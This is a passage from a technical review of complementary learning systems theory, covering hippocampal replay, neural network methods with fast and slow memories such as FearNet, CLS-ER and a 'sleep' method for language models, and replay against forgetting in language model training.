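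The hippocampus can keep memories separate because few of its neurons are active at once. Suppose a region has 100,000 neurons and each experience activates a random 1% of them. Any two experiences then activate 1,000 neurons each, with about 10 in common. If each activated 20%, they would share about 4,000 of their 20,000 neurons, and changing the connections to store one would disturb the other far more. In *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, O'Reilly and Norman support this part of the theory by pointing out that activity is much sparser in the hippocampus than in the neocortex.

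The division is less clear in some experiments. *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* found separation of related memories across much of the human neocortex, where the theory predicts overlap. The paper suggests that overlap may take more time or experience to develop than a short experiment allows.

### Replay in sleep and rest

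In 1995 the evidence for replay came from recordings in rats. During deep sleep and quiet wakefulness, neurons in the hippocampus fire together in bursts of about a tenth of a second, called sharp waves. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 neurons at once while rats explored an enclosure and during sleep before and after. Neurons that had fired together during exploration also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed, but not in the sleep before. Experience therefore affects later brain activity, but this correlation does not show that memory depends on this reactivation. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence of the hippocampus reactivating patterns in the neocortex.

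To show that replay matters, researchers have to disrupt it. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which genetically modified mice learned to fear a place, and researchers then used light to block the output of CA3. This reduced the bursts that accompany replay and impaired consolidation. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites several other studies as evidence that such bursts are necessary for consolidation. Blocking CA3 may have other effects too, but these results are much stronger evidence than the recordings alone.

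They do not test the claim in the theory that matters most for forgetting, that the brain interleaves new memories with old ones. The old material could come from everyday life, since a person who learns about penguins continues to see sparrows. In 1995, McClelland and colleagues also speculated that memories reactivated in deep sleep might prime related knowledge in the neocortex, which would then become active in dreaming sleep.

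The 2016 update gives replay a wider role. The brain may replay rewarding or surprising events more often than they occurred, so that one encounter with a lion at the water hole affects learning more than a hundred uneventful visits. The hippocampus can also support some generalization by itself. If a person has seen A with B, and B with C, reactivating both memories together can reveal the link between A and C.

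### New facts that fit old knowledge

The most direct challenge to the theory came from Dorothy Tse and colleagues in 2007. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, describes their experiment:

1. Over several weeks, rats learned six pairs of flavours and places. A flavour in the start box told them where in an arena to dig for more of the same food.
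2. The rats then had one trial with each of two new flavours, whose food lay in new places close to old ones.
3. The next day, they dug in the correct new places far more than elsewhere.
4. Two days after the new trials, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats.
5. After recovery, these rats remembered the old and the new pairs as well as the others did, but could not learn two further pairs.

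The neocortex had apparently stored the new pairs within 48 hours, much faster than the theory seemed to allow. In an unfamiliar arena, even intact rats learned new pairs slowly. A schema, an organized body of knowledge with a place for the new fact, made the faster learning possible.

McClelland replies that the penguin was an unusually awkward example. He taught Rumelhart's network about a trout with the same properties as a known fish, or a cardinal with the same properties as a known bird. The network learned either one quickly, without interleaving and with hardly any damage to its other knowledge. Training on either fact about the cardinal moves its input weights towards a bird's hidden pattern. Once the cardinal produces that pattern, the rest of the network already gives the right answers, so the error disappears before the shared weights have changed much. With the penguin, training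 on one fact moves the input weights towards a bird's pattern and training on the other moves them towards a fish's, so the shared weights have to change.

The simulation fits the rats' results well, but it also changes the theory. In the revised theory, the neocortex isn't always slow, because how fast it can safely learn depends on what it already knows.

### Replaying only what is related

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, made this dependence precise with a network that has no nonlinear functions. Such a network learns a set of distinctions, for example between plants and animals or between birds and fish. For each distinction, the strength a grows over time t according to

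a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a(0) − 1)

Here s is the distinction's full strength in the data, a(0) is how much of that strength the network has learned at the start, and τ sets the time scale. If s is 2 and a(0) is 0.001, a takes 1.9τ to reach 1. If a(0) is 0.5, it takes 0.27τ.

Most new things are partly familiar. The researchers trained the network on eight items and then added one such case, a sparrowhawk, which was small like the known sparrow, fierce like the known hawk, and had one feature of its own. When the network trained on the sparrowhawk alone, its squared error on this item quickly fell from 9 to about 2.5, because it could treat the sparrowhawk as an average bird. Reducing the remaining error damaged what it had learned about the other birds and, to a smaller extent, the fish. Interleaved training caused only mild, temporary interference, but the network took as long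 to learn the new distinction as an untrained network would have.

McClelland and colleagues note that the new places in Tse's rat experiment were right beside old ones, so the rats could have succeeded by going to a place they already knew. This weakens the lesson of the experiment, which may have tested only the easy part of consolidation.

It would be impractical for the brain to replay everything it knows for each new fact. Learning about the sparrowhawk disturbed only related items, so the researchers tried replaying old items in proportion to their similarity to the sparrowhawk. The table shows the average number of presentations per round of training.

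| Schedule | Sparrowhawk | Each other bird | Each fish | Each plant | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full interleaving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | All items learned |
| Weighted by similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 | Almost the same progress per round |
| Evenly reduced | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.4 | New distinction took almost twice as many rounds |

Choosing related items cut the number of presentations by more than 60% with almost no loss of performance. Aljundi and colleagues use a similar idea in their method, which replays the examples most at risk of being forgotten. However, this dataset was designed so that the plants shared no features with the animals, which protected the plants from interference. In a larger body of knowledge it may be much harder to tell in advance which old items a new one will disturb.

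### When consolidation does harm

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that the brain should transfer a memory from the hippocampus to the neocortex only when this improves its predictions about new situations. The theory as described so far treats every stored experience as worth transferring. Their model has a "teacher" that represents the environment, a "student" that represents the neocortex and a "notebook" that represents the hippocampus. The notebook stores the teacher's examples immediately and replays them to the student, which learns by gradient descent.

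Too much replay can cause overfitting, in which a network learns the noise in its examples along with the rule. Suppose the correct output is always the first of two input numbers. The notebook holds two examples, the input (1, 0) with output 1 and the input (1, 0.1) with output 1.2, where the extra 0.2 is noise. Early in training, the student's weights are close to (1.10, 0.05). For the new input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 0, they give about 0.05. But the only weights that reproduce both stored examples exactly are (1, 2), which give 2 for the new input. More replay moves the student toward these weights, so its predictions for new inputs get worse even as it recalls the stored examples more accurately.

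The same happened in the simulations, where the notebook held 100 examples and the student had 100 inputs. When the teacher had no noise, more replay always helped. With moderate noise, replay improved the student's predictions at first and then made them worse. With strong noise, any replay was harmful. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain estimates how predictable a relationship is and stops consolidating it before more replay would worsen predictions, so unpredictable details stay in the hippocampus permanently. For example, after a day at a lake, a girl should consolidate the fact that strawberries taste sweet, but not the coincidence that her father's shirt matched their colour.

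This could explain why brain damage sometimes spares old memories and sometimes erases old and recent ones alike, which is hard to reconcile with complete transfer. In the model, damage spares old memories of predictable experiences but erases memories of unpredictable ones, whether old or recent. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to measure predictability in most past experiments. Until someone varies it deliberately, the account can too easily fit either result.

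### People who lose old knowledge

*Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018) cites two lines of research suggesting that people sometimes forget catastrophically, despite the brain's protection against it. In one, infants a few months old learn to recognize cats and dogs from pictures. Learning the second category can disrupt their memory of the first, depending on the order in which they learn them. But these experiments last only minutes, which leaves little time for consolidation.

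The other is a 2003 study by Christophe Pallier and colleagues of adults adopted from Korea by French families as children. The adoptees seemed to have lost their first language. They could not pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages, and their brains responded to Korean much as native French speakers' brains did.

Later work on relearning suggests that some of a forgotten first language survives. In 2017 Jiyoun Choi, Mirjam Broersma and Anne Cutler trained 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea, none of whom consciously knew any Korean, to distinguish Korean consonants. They learned faster than 29 Dutch speakers without this background. As in Hetherington and Seidenberg's networks, relearning revealed knowledge that a test of recall had missed. However, an advantage with consonants does not show that words or grammar survive.

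The adoptees' loss is compatible with the theory, in which old knowledge is protected only if old examples keep returning. A child who moves to France and hears only French is much like the network that trained only on the penguin. In 1995, McClelland and colleagues reported a similar effect that Michael Merzenich had found in the sensory cortex. Highly repetitive movements made neurons there respond more and more alike, and the affected limb lost coordination. Practising a varied set of exercises could reverse this in monkeys and people.

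### Requirements and facts about mammals

Some of the theory applies to any learner that stores what it learns only in shared, adjustable weights. Such a learner has to average over many noisy experiences to find their common structure. If it makes large weight changes to learn something that conflicts with its existing knowledge, it will damage that knowledge unless old examples or some other constraint prevent this. It also risks overfitting if it replays only a few memories.

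Two learning systems are not required in the same sense, although Kumaran and colleagues say that intelligent agents must have both. A learner must somehow keep single experiences if it is to act on them later or replay them, but a plain list of stored examples can do this, as the replay buffers of artificial networks show. In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the notebook helped little when the student had direct access to plenty of data.

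The hippocampus, bursts of activity during sleep and consolidation that can take years in humans are features of mammalian memory. An engineer can instead store exact copies of training examples for as long as storage and the law allow, and replay them at any time.

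## Networks with a fast memory and a slow memory

Engineers have implemented the fast and slow learners of complementary learning systems theory in several ways: two weights per connection, two networks, averaged copies of one network and, most recently, a chain of memories inside a language model. Nearly all of these systems also use replay, distillation or extra parameters, so it is hard to tell how much the difference in learning speed contributes.

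### Two weights or two networks

Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut built an early network of this kind in 1987, before the theory existed. Each connection had a slow weight, which changed little and kept what it learned, and a fast weight, which changed a lot and soon decayed towards zero. The network used the sum of the two.

In the two-weight example, suppose the slow weights are (1, 1), which solve task A, and the network learns task B with its fast weights alone. The fast weights become (−1, 0), so the sum of the slow and fast weights is (0, 1) and the output on A falls from 2 to 1. As the fast weights decay, the sum returns to (1, 1), and the network recovers A but loses B. It can keep B only if the slow weights learn it too, but training them on B alone would damage A in the usual way.

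Hinton and Plaut mainly used fast weights to recover old memories. After new learning had blurred a set of old associations, retraining on a few of them restored much of the rest, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the interference.

Robert French's 1997 design used two networks, one for learning new patterns and one for storage. The learning network trained on each new pattern along with pseudo-rehearsal examples from the storage network. The combined knowledge then went back to the storage network. Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset independently published a similar design the same year.

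### FearNet

*FearNet* (Kemker and Kanan, 2017) added a third part that decides which memory to use. The idea came from a study of mice by Takashi Kitamura and colleagues, in which the amygdala, a region that regulates fear, retrieved a fear memory from the hippocampus at first and from the prefrontal cortex as the memory aged.

FearNet does not learn to see. A network already trained on ImageNet turns each picture into 2,048 features, and FearNet learns to classify these. It starts with half of the classes and then learns the others one at a time:

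1. The recent memory stores every new example with its label. To classify an input, it finds the nearest stored example of each class and scores the class by one divided by the distance. If the nearest robin is at distance 1 and the nearest trout at distance 3, the probabilities are 75% and 25%.
2. The long-term memory is an autoencoder that also classifies. For each class it has learned, FearNet keeps the mean and the covariance of the encoder's outputs, which describe where they lie and how they vary together.
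3. A selector network estimates which memory holds the answer. FearNet weights the recent memory's confidence by this estimate and compares the result with the long-term memory's confidence.
4. After every ten new classes, FearNet sleeps. It draws random codes from the statistics of each old class, and the decoder turns them into imitation examples. The long-term memory trains on these together with everything in the recent memory, which FearNet then empties.

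The table shows average accuracy over all stages of learning, as a share of the accuracy of a network trained offline on all the data. GeppNet, an earlier design based on the same theory, keeps all its training examples.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | 200 bird species | 100 kinds of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeppNet | 0.754 | 0.645 | 0.879 |
| iCaRL | 0.749 | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| FearNet | 0.947 | 0.891 | 0.932 |
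| FearNet, told which memory to use | 1.002 | 0.936 | 0.972 |

FearNet also needed less storage for CIFAR-100 (10.7 megabytes) than iCaRL (17.6 megabytes) or GeppNet (4.1 gigabytes). However, all the methods used the same fixed features, whereas iCaRL normally learns its own.

The last row shows how much accuracy FearNet loses because it has to choose between two memories. On CIFAR-100, it would have matched offline training if it had always consulted the right one. Wrong choices lowered accuracy most on the newest class. For sounds, accuracy on that class was 70.1% with perfect selection and 45.5% with the selector. Modular networks have the same difficulty choosing a module when they aren't told which task they are doing.

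When Kemker and Kanan let FearNet learn more bird species before each sleep, it kept the original classes better but recalled recent ones less well. Each sleep slightly disturbs the long-term weights, while a longer wait leaves the recent memory with more classes to tell apart.

FearNet's score also depended on what it learned first. It scored 0.854 when it learned the CIFAR-100 pictures before the sounds, but only 0.634 in the reverse order.

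### Slowly averaged copies

CLS-ER, which Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022) introduced in *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, needs neither a selector nor a generator. It has a replay buffer of real examples and three networks of the same design. The working network trains by gradient descent on new and stored examples. The other two, the plastic and the stable network, never train directly. After each step, each of them has a fixed chance of moving towards the working network:

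θ_copy ← α θ_copy + (1 − α) θ_working

Here θ stands for all the weights of a network, and α is a number just below 1. The plastic copy updates more often than the stable one, so it reflects more recent learning. For each stored example, the method trains the working network to match the outputs of whichever copy gives the correct class a higher probability. The stable copy makes the final predictions.

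The formula is the same running average that McClelland and colleagues used to explain why the neocortex learns slowly, with 1 − α as the learning rate. Averaging alone only delays forgetting. If α is 0.9 and the working network in the two-weight example jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the copy's first weight is still 0.35 after ten updates but falls below 0.01 after fifty. The copy can keep the old task permanently only if the working network also keeps it, which requires replay.

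The code repository, *CLS ER*, lists the method's class-incremental accuracy with 200 stored images. The comparison figures come from Buzzega and colleagues, who used the same task splits.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain experience replay | 44.8% | 8.5% |
| Dark experience replay | 61.9% | 11.9% |
| Dark experience replay with labels | 64.9% | 11.0% |
| CLS-ER | 66.2% | 23.5% |

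On CIFAR-10, dark experience replay achieved nearly the whole gain with a single network by training it to match its own stored outputs. Distillation on stored examples therefore seems to matter more on this dataset than the averaged copies. On Tiny ImageNet, CLS-ER was about twice as accurate as dark experience replay, so the copies probably do help on harder data. Part of this improvement may have little to do with memory, since averaging a network's weights over many steps often improves its predictions even when the task never changes.

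It is also unclear whether a system needs two averaged copies. *TriRE* (2023) keeps only one, and it did better on three datasets than a version of CLS-ER with one copy. But *TriRE* also protects important weights and reserves parts of the network for particular tasks, so the comparison does not show that one copy is enough.

### Learning with and without labels

The fast and slow networks in CLS-ER learn the same thing at different rates, but those in *DualNet* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2021) have different tasks. The slow network learns general visual features without labels, and a smaller, fast network learns to classify images.

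The slow network trains on new and stored images by self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. The system makes two distorted versions of each image, for instance by cropping it differently, and computes the features of both. C_ij measures how strongly feature i of the first version correlates with feature j of the second across a batch. The loss is

L = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ C_ij², with the second sum over all i ≠ j

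The first part is low when each feature responds the same way to both versions and so describes the object rather than the distortion. The second part, weighted by λ, is low when different features carry different information.

The fast network takes the same image as input and adjusts the slow network's features before classifying the image. Its classification errors also train the slow network, which keeps the general features useful for the task. The slow network can keep improving when labels are late or missing, because its own loss doesn't need them.

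*Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (2022), the extended version of the paper, also describes fast and slow updates within the slow network's training. For data that arrive only once, the optimizer takes several trial steps and then moves the actual weights only part of the way to the result. This version also adds dropout between the two networks, which makes the fast network less dependent on particular features from the slow one and helps when tasks are unrelated.

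DualNet beat earlier methods by a large margin on two image benchmarks, CORe50 and miniImageNet, but its slow network requires an additional loss and extra training. *Label-Efficient Online Continual Object Detection in Streaming Video* (2022) argues that the slow network needs many more iterations on large batches, which delays the fast network, and that two learners replaying the same small buffer can easily overfit to it. The paper's own system, which detects objects in video, updates the slow network directly from the fast network's weights, much as CLS-ER does.

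### A Hopfield memory and an autoencoder

*A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the brain theory. Its fast memory is a modern Hopfield network, which stores patterns and, given a noisy or partial cue, settles on a similar stored pattern. Its slow memory is a variational autoencoder.

They trained the system on Split MNIST. After the first pair of digits, they stored the autoencoder's codes for 5% of those images, about 600, in the Hopfield network. Each code was a list of 48 numbers. During later training, they cued the Hopfield network with random noise. It settled on a pattern, which the decoder turned into an image, and the autoencoder trained on equal numbers of these images and new ones.

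| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained autoencoder | 8.92% |
| Sequential training without replay | 67.75% |
| Autoencoder with Hopfield memory | 89.71% |
| Joint training | 95.55% |

These scores are not comparable with other results on Split MNIST, because the system only redraws each test image. A separate classifier, trained on all the digits at once, then labels the redrawn image. This is why even the unprotected autoencoder scored 67.75%, while an unprotected classifier scores about 20%.

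Jun and colleagues also looked for the division of labour that the theory describes. The Hopfield network kept images of the same digit further apart than the autoencoder did, which fits the hippocampus's role in separating memories. The autoencoder was better at restoring digits with a black square over the middle. They interpret this as pattern completion, which they assign to the neocortex, although Kumaran and colleagues assign the completion of single memories to area CA3 of the hippocampus.

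The Hopfield network may not be essential to the gain in accuracy. Jun and colleagues set it to recall individual memories, so during replay it works much like a list of stored codes that the system samples at random. REMIND replays compressed features from such a list. A comparison with a plain list would show whether the Hopfield network adds anything.

### Nested Learning and the Hope architecture

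*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) extends the idea from two speeds to a whole range. It compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers let the model use the text it is given, and their contents change with every token (a word or part of a word). Feedforward layers hold what the model learned in training and do not change afterwards. The transformer has nothing between these two speeds to turn recent text into lasting knowledge.

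Behrouz and colleagues therefore replace the single feedforward layer with a chain of them, which they call a continuum memory system. Each block in the chain adds up its gradients over a certain number of steps and then applies them all at once:

θ ← θ − Σ η_t ∇L(θ; x_t), summed over the C steps since the last update

Here x_t is the input at step t, η_t is the learning rate, and C is the block's update period. If three blocks have periods of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, over 10,000 steps they update ten times, twice and once, respectively. The fast block adapts to recent text and soon overwrites it. The slow blocks change less often, so the model can recover some of what the fast block has lost.

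Brain waves loosely motivate the use of fast and slow memories. They range from fast gamma waves, at 30 to 150 cycles per second, to slow waves below 8 cycles per second, which researchers associate with memory consolidation. *Nested Learning* also applies the idea to training algorithms. Momentum, for example, keeps a running average of past gradients, so it is also a kind of memory with its own speed.

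The Hope architecture combines such a chain with a sequence model that learns how to update itself. Its weakness is that, under the update formula, a slow block that adds up gradients from task B alone still moves towards a solution of B, only later and in one large step. In its next paper, the team acknowledges that Hope only postpones forgetting, since old and new knowledge still compete for the same weights, and adds that forgetting can happen when all the blocks update at the same step, as they do at step 10,000 in the example.

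### Sleep for language models

That next paper is *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues. Google Research presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026, in *The sleep framework*. It gives new knowledge its own parameters and lets the model rehearse while it receives no new data. Sleep begins whenever a block in the chain is due for an update, before the update can erase anything:

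1. The model computes the block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. The next slower block gains a low-rank expert.
3. A copy of the model as it was before the update serves as the teacher. The student has the new weights and the new expert, but not the experts that the fast block had collected in earlier sleeps.
4. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Only the new expert trains, so the slower block's old weights stay as they were.
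5. The model applies the update, resets the fast block's old experts and switches on the new one.

Step 4 begins with distillation, which matches the student's probabilities for each token to the teacher's, partly on text that the student generates. An imitation exercise follows, in which the student is given the beginning of a text by the teacher and continues it. The student receives a reward if its continuation means the same as the teacher's, and a further reward for similar wording. If two of ten tokens need changing, the reward for wording is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

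If the three blocks have periods of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the middle block can collect up to five experts before the model distils them into the slowest block and resets them. The slowest block has no slower block to distil into, so its experts accumulate. The developer reserves the parameters for these experts from the start and switches them on one by one. This is a form of network growth with a fixed limit. Once the reserved parameters run out, the slowest block must stop gaining experts or overwrite old ones.

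After consolidation, the model "dreams" by writing its own training text about recent material. While it writes, each router also picks one expert at random to bring in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The model is rewarded for a text if the copy trained on it does better on the task, so it learns to write more texts of that kind. The dreaming stage builds on SEAL, a 2025 method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues in which a language model learns to write useful training data for itself.

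### Results of the sleep method

The researchers first tested consolidation without dreaming, using Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights on three class-incremental text datasets. CLINC has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, Banking has 77 kinds of customer question, and the version of DBpedia they used has 70 categories of encyclopedia entry. The baselines were EWC, the same training without sleep, Hope without the distillation step, and InCA, which uses a separate learner to shortlist likely classes for the prompt. Hope with sleep was the most accurate on all three datasets.

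In another test, a model had to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its training data, after receiving material about them. When it learned each language separately, ordinary in-context learning (using material in the prompt without changing any weights) worked reasonably well. When it learned the two in sequence, most of the gain disappeared. Hope with sleep kept much more of the gain, and with three consolidation stages it came close to its results for each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one of the languages. The test covered only two languages, so it does not show how well the method would work on a much longer sequence.

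Three further tests required the model to use long texts: medical records, research papers, and documents with many scattered facts to look up. Sleep beat in-context learning and two methods that compress the text, DuoAttention and Cartridges. On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for an answer through a very long text, Sleep's accuracy stayed almost perfect up to 10 million tokens. Two other small models designed for long texts did about as well up to about 1 million tokens, then declined sharply. The larger GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but this comparison is less fair because both are now old and the small models had trained on the benchmark's own tasks. Without that training, the small models did much worse.

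The full method, with dreaming, scored 80% on a set of visual puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the difference is three attempts out of forty.

Sleep also makes each training step take about four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. On three mathematics competitions, however, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long overall to reach the same scores.

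### Which gains come from two speeds

Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and test the rest, give a partial answer. The most informative ablation for the sleep method measured how well a model answered questions about passages it had studied but that were no longer in its input. The model studied either one passage or 200.

| Version | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
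| Model that never saw the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Four levels, without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Four levels, without selecting dreams | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Four levels, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the self-written text. Removing it lowers performance by 13.2 points for one passage and 10.0 for 200, while going from two memory levels to four adds only 0.8 and 1.9. SEAL has no chain of memories, yet comes within 3 points of the full method. Consolidation without dreaming improves on fine-tuning by 2.3 points for one passage and 4.2 for 200, so consolidation may matter more as material accumulates.

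The mathematics tests separate distillation from extra parameters. The figures are averages over three competitions, for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.4% |
| Self-distillation alone | 63.0% |
| Self-distillation with new experts | 64.0% |
| Sleep without new experts | 63.7% |
| Sleep without the imitation exercise | 63.2% |
| Full consolidation | 64.8% |

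New experts add about one point with or without the imitation exercise. When the experts are in place, the exercise adds slightly less than one point in the first comparison and about one and a half in the second.

The competitions have only about 90 problems in total, so one point is roughly one problem. They also measure mathematical skill, not whether the model has kept earlier knowledge.

The quality of replay made a large difference in FearNet. When Kemker and Kanan stored only how much each number in a class's codes varied, and not how the numbers varied together, the imitation examples became less realistic. With both memories and the sleep schedule unchanged, the score on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.959 to 0.800.

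Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Episodic looking*, tested a fast memory that works without replay. Their slow memory is an image network with frozen weights. The fast memory looks at each picture eight times and learns, by trial and error, to strengthen or weaken some of the slow memory's features until the answer improves. The system forgot less than the image network did when trained alone on the new data. But it was slightly less accurate overall than simpler methods, which also use a frozen network and let only a few units respond at a time. Freezing and sparse activity may therefore account for much of the protection. Rawlinson and Kowadlo think the frozen features limited the system, and they plan to replay the fast memory's contents to the slow memory.

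The best evidence that update speed itself matters comes from the long-text tests of the sleep method, where performance fell when the slowest block was updated more often. Adding consolidation stages improved performance, but each stage also adds distillation, so that result is weaker evidence about speed. A cleaner experiment would compare a chain of blocks with different update periods to one where every block has the same period, using a long sequence of tasks and keeping the blocks, parameters and amount of replay the same.

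## Forgetting in large language models

A large language model trains in several stages, and each later stage can damage what the model learned before. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Continued pretraining does the same with new text, such as legal documents or text in another language. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

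Few language models come with a clear list of old tasks on which to test for forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* points out that forgetting may damage broad abilities and that the boundaries between tasks are often unclear.

### What a model loses at each stage

In continued pretraining, researchers usually measure forgetting by how much the loss rises on held-out text from the earlier training dataset. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 405 million weights on the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then on German web text. Its loss on the Pile rose by 1.39 nats, from 2.17 to 3.56, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to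 the correct tokens fell to a quarter of what it had been.

After supervised fine-tuning, researchers more often measure forgetting with benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU for academic subjects, HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for school mathematics. Averaging the scores can hide a severe drop on one benchmark. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least 3 points and only 30 fell by that much. But fine-tuning the larger model on medical exam questions cut its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the effects of safety training. After the smaller model was fine-tuned on questions about what pronouns refer to, it refused 75.5% of harmful requests, down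 from 88.0%.

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce performance on general benchmarks less, although *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* found that a model can lose rare successful solutions during this training.

### How much old text is enough

Developers who still have the pretraining text can replay some of it. Storing the text is rarely a problem, but replay takes up training time, so within a fixed budget each replayed token replaces a new one. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this trade-off by training their model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German. The table gives the final losses in nats. Before the second round, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

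| Share of old text | English: old text | English: new text | German: old text | German: new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% old text removed two thirds of the forgetting in the English case and about half in the German one, while barely affecting how well the model learned the new text. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for English and 25% for German, which brought the average loss on old and new text close to that of joint training. The same approach matched joint training for a model with 10 billion weights in the English case. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 30% old text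 when it trained its DeepSeek-V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning uses far less new data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and found that 1% of old text was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. From 1,500 runs on 12 kinds of text, they fitted the formula

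Old-text loss after = old-text loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

D is the number of new tokens available, N the number of weights and p the share of old text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. Replay has the same effect as multiplying N by 1 + Bp. For program code from GitHub, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61, so 1% of old text multiplies N by about 16 and divides the middle term by 16^0.61, or about 5.4. The same 1% divides that term by only 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, and by about 28 for mathematics problems, which differ from it.

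Bethune and colleagues also fitted the formula to only their smaller models and datasets, then used it to predict the results for larger ones. The average error was 0.83% of the old-text loss. The error is larger relative to the forgetting itself, because most of that loss was there before fine-tuning. On a loss of 3 nats, the error would be 0.025 nats, a sizeable part of the forgetting in the mildest cases.

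The 1% and 25% figures are compatible because the German data contained thousands of times as many tokens as the largest fine-tuning set, and the change of language was a larger shift.

The replayed text also has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of old text, long training runs repeated the same passages until the model overfitted them. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that, with the same replay budget, replaying one short biography of every person led to noticeably less forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people.

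The choice of examples to replay matters more when fewer are replayed. In *SuRe* (2025), a model learned a sequence of tasks with a replay buffer of 300 examples. Filling the buffer with surprising examples instead of random ones raised final accuracy by 0.9 points when the model replayed one example for every two new ones, and by 1.7 points when it replayed one for every sixteen.

### Replaying what the model is losing

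A fixed share spends as much training on old text that the model still predicts well as on text it is forgetting. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new text compete for places in each batch instead:

1. Draw twice as many candidates as the batch can hold, half from old text and half from new.
2. Score each old text by how far its loss has risen since the start.
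3. Score each new text by how far its loss lies above that of a specialist, a copy of the model already trained on the new data alone.
4. Train on the candidates with the highest scores.

Suppose an old news article had a loss of 2.0 nats at the start and now has a loss of 2.3, while a new court ruling has a loss of 1.8 and the specialist reaches 1.6 on it. The article scores 0.3 and the ruling 0.2, so the article gets the place in the batch. Every old text scores zero at the start, so the batches are mostly new text at first, and replay increases only as the model begins to forget.

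With legal text and a model of 12 billion weights, this method reduced the rise in loss on old text to 0.071 nats, from 0.125 with fixed 10% replay, at the same loss on the new text. The average drop on benchmarks shrank from 6.7 to 4.9 points. The method also worked with models of 4 and 9 billion weights whose pretraining data are not public. For these, Thede and colleagues used another model's pretraining text instead, but the gain on benchmarks was smaller. The method requires additional training because the specialist must first be trained to convergence.

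Replay can even help a model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, mixed general web text into the final stage of training without increasing the total number of steps. This made the model's use of new data 1.87 times as efficient for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Bethune and colleagues saw a similar effect when new data were scarce, and attributed it to reduced overfitting.

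### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

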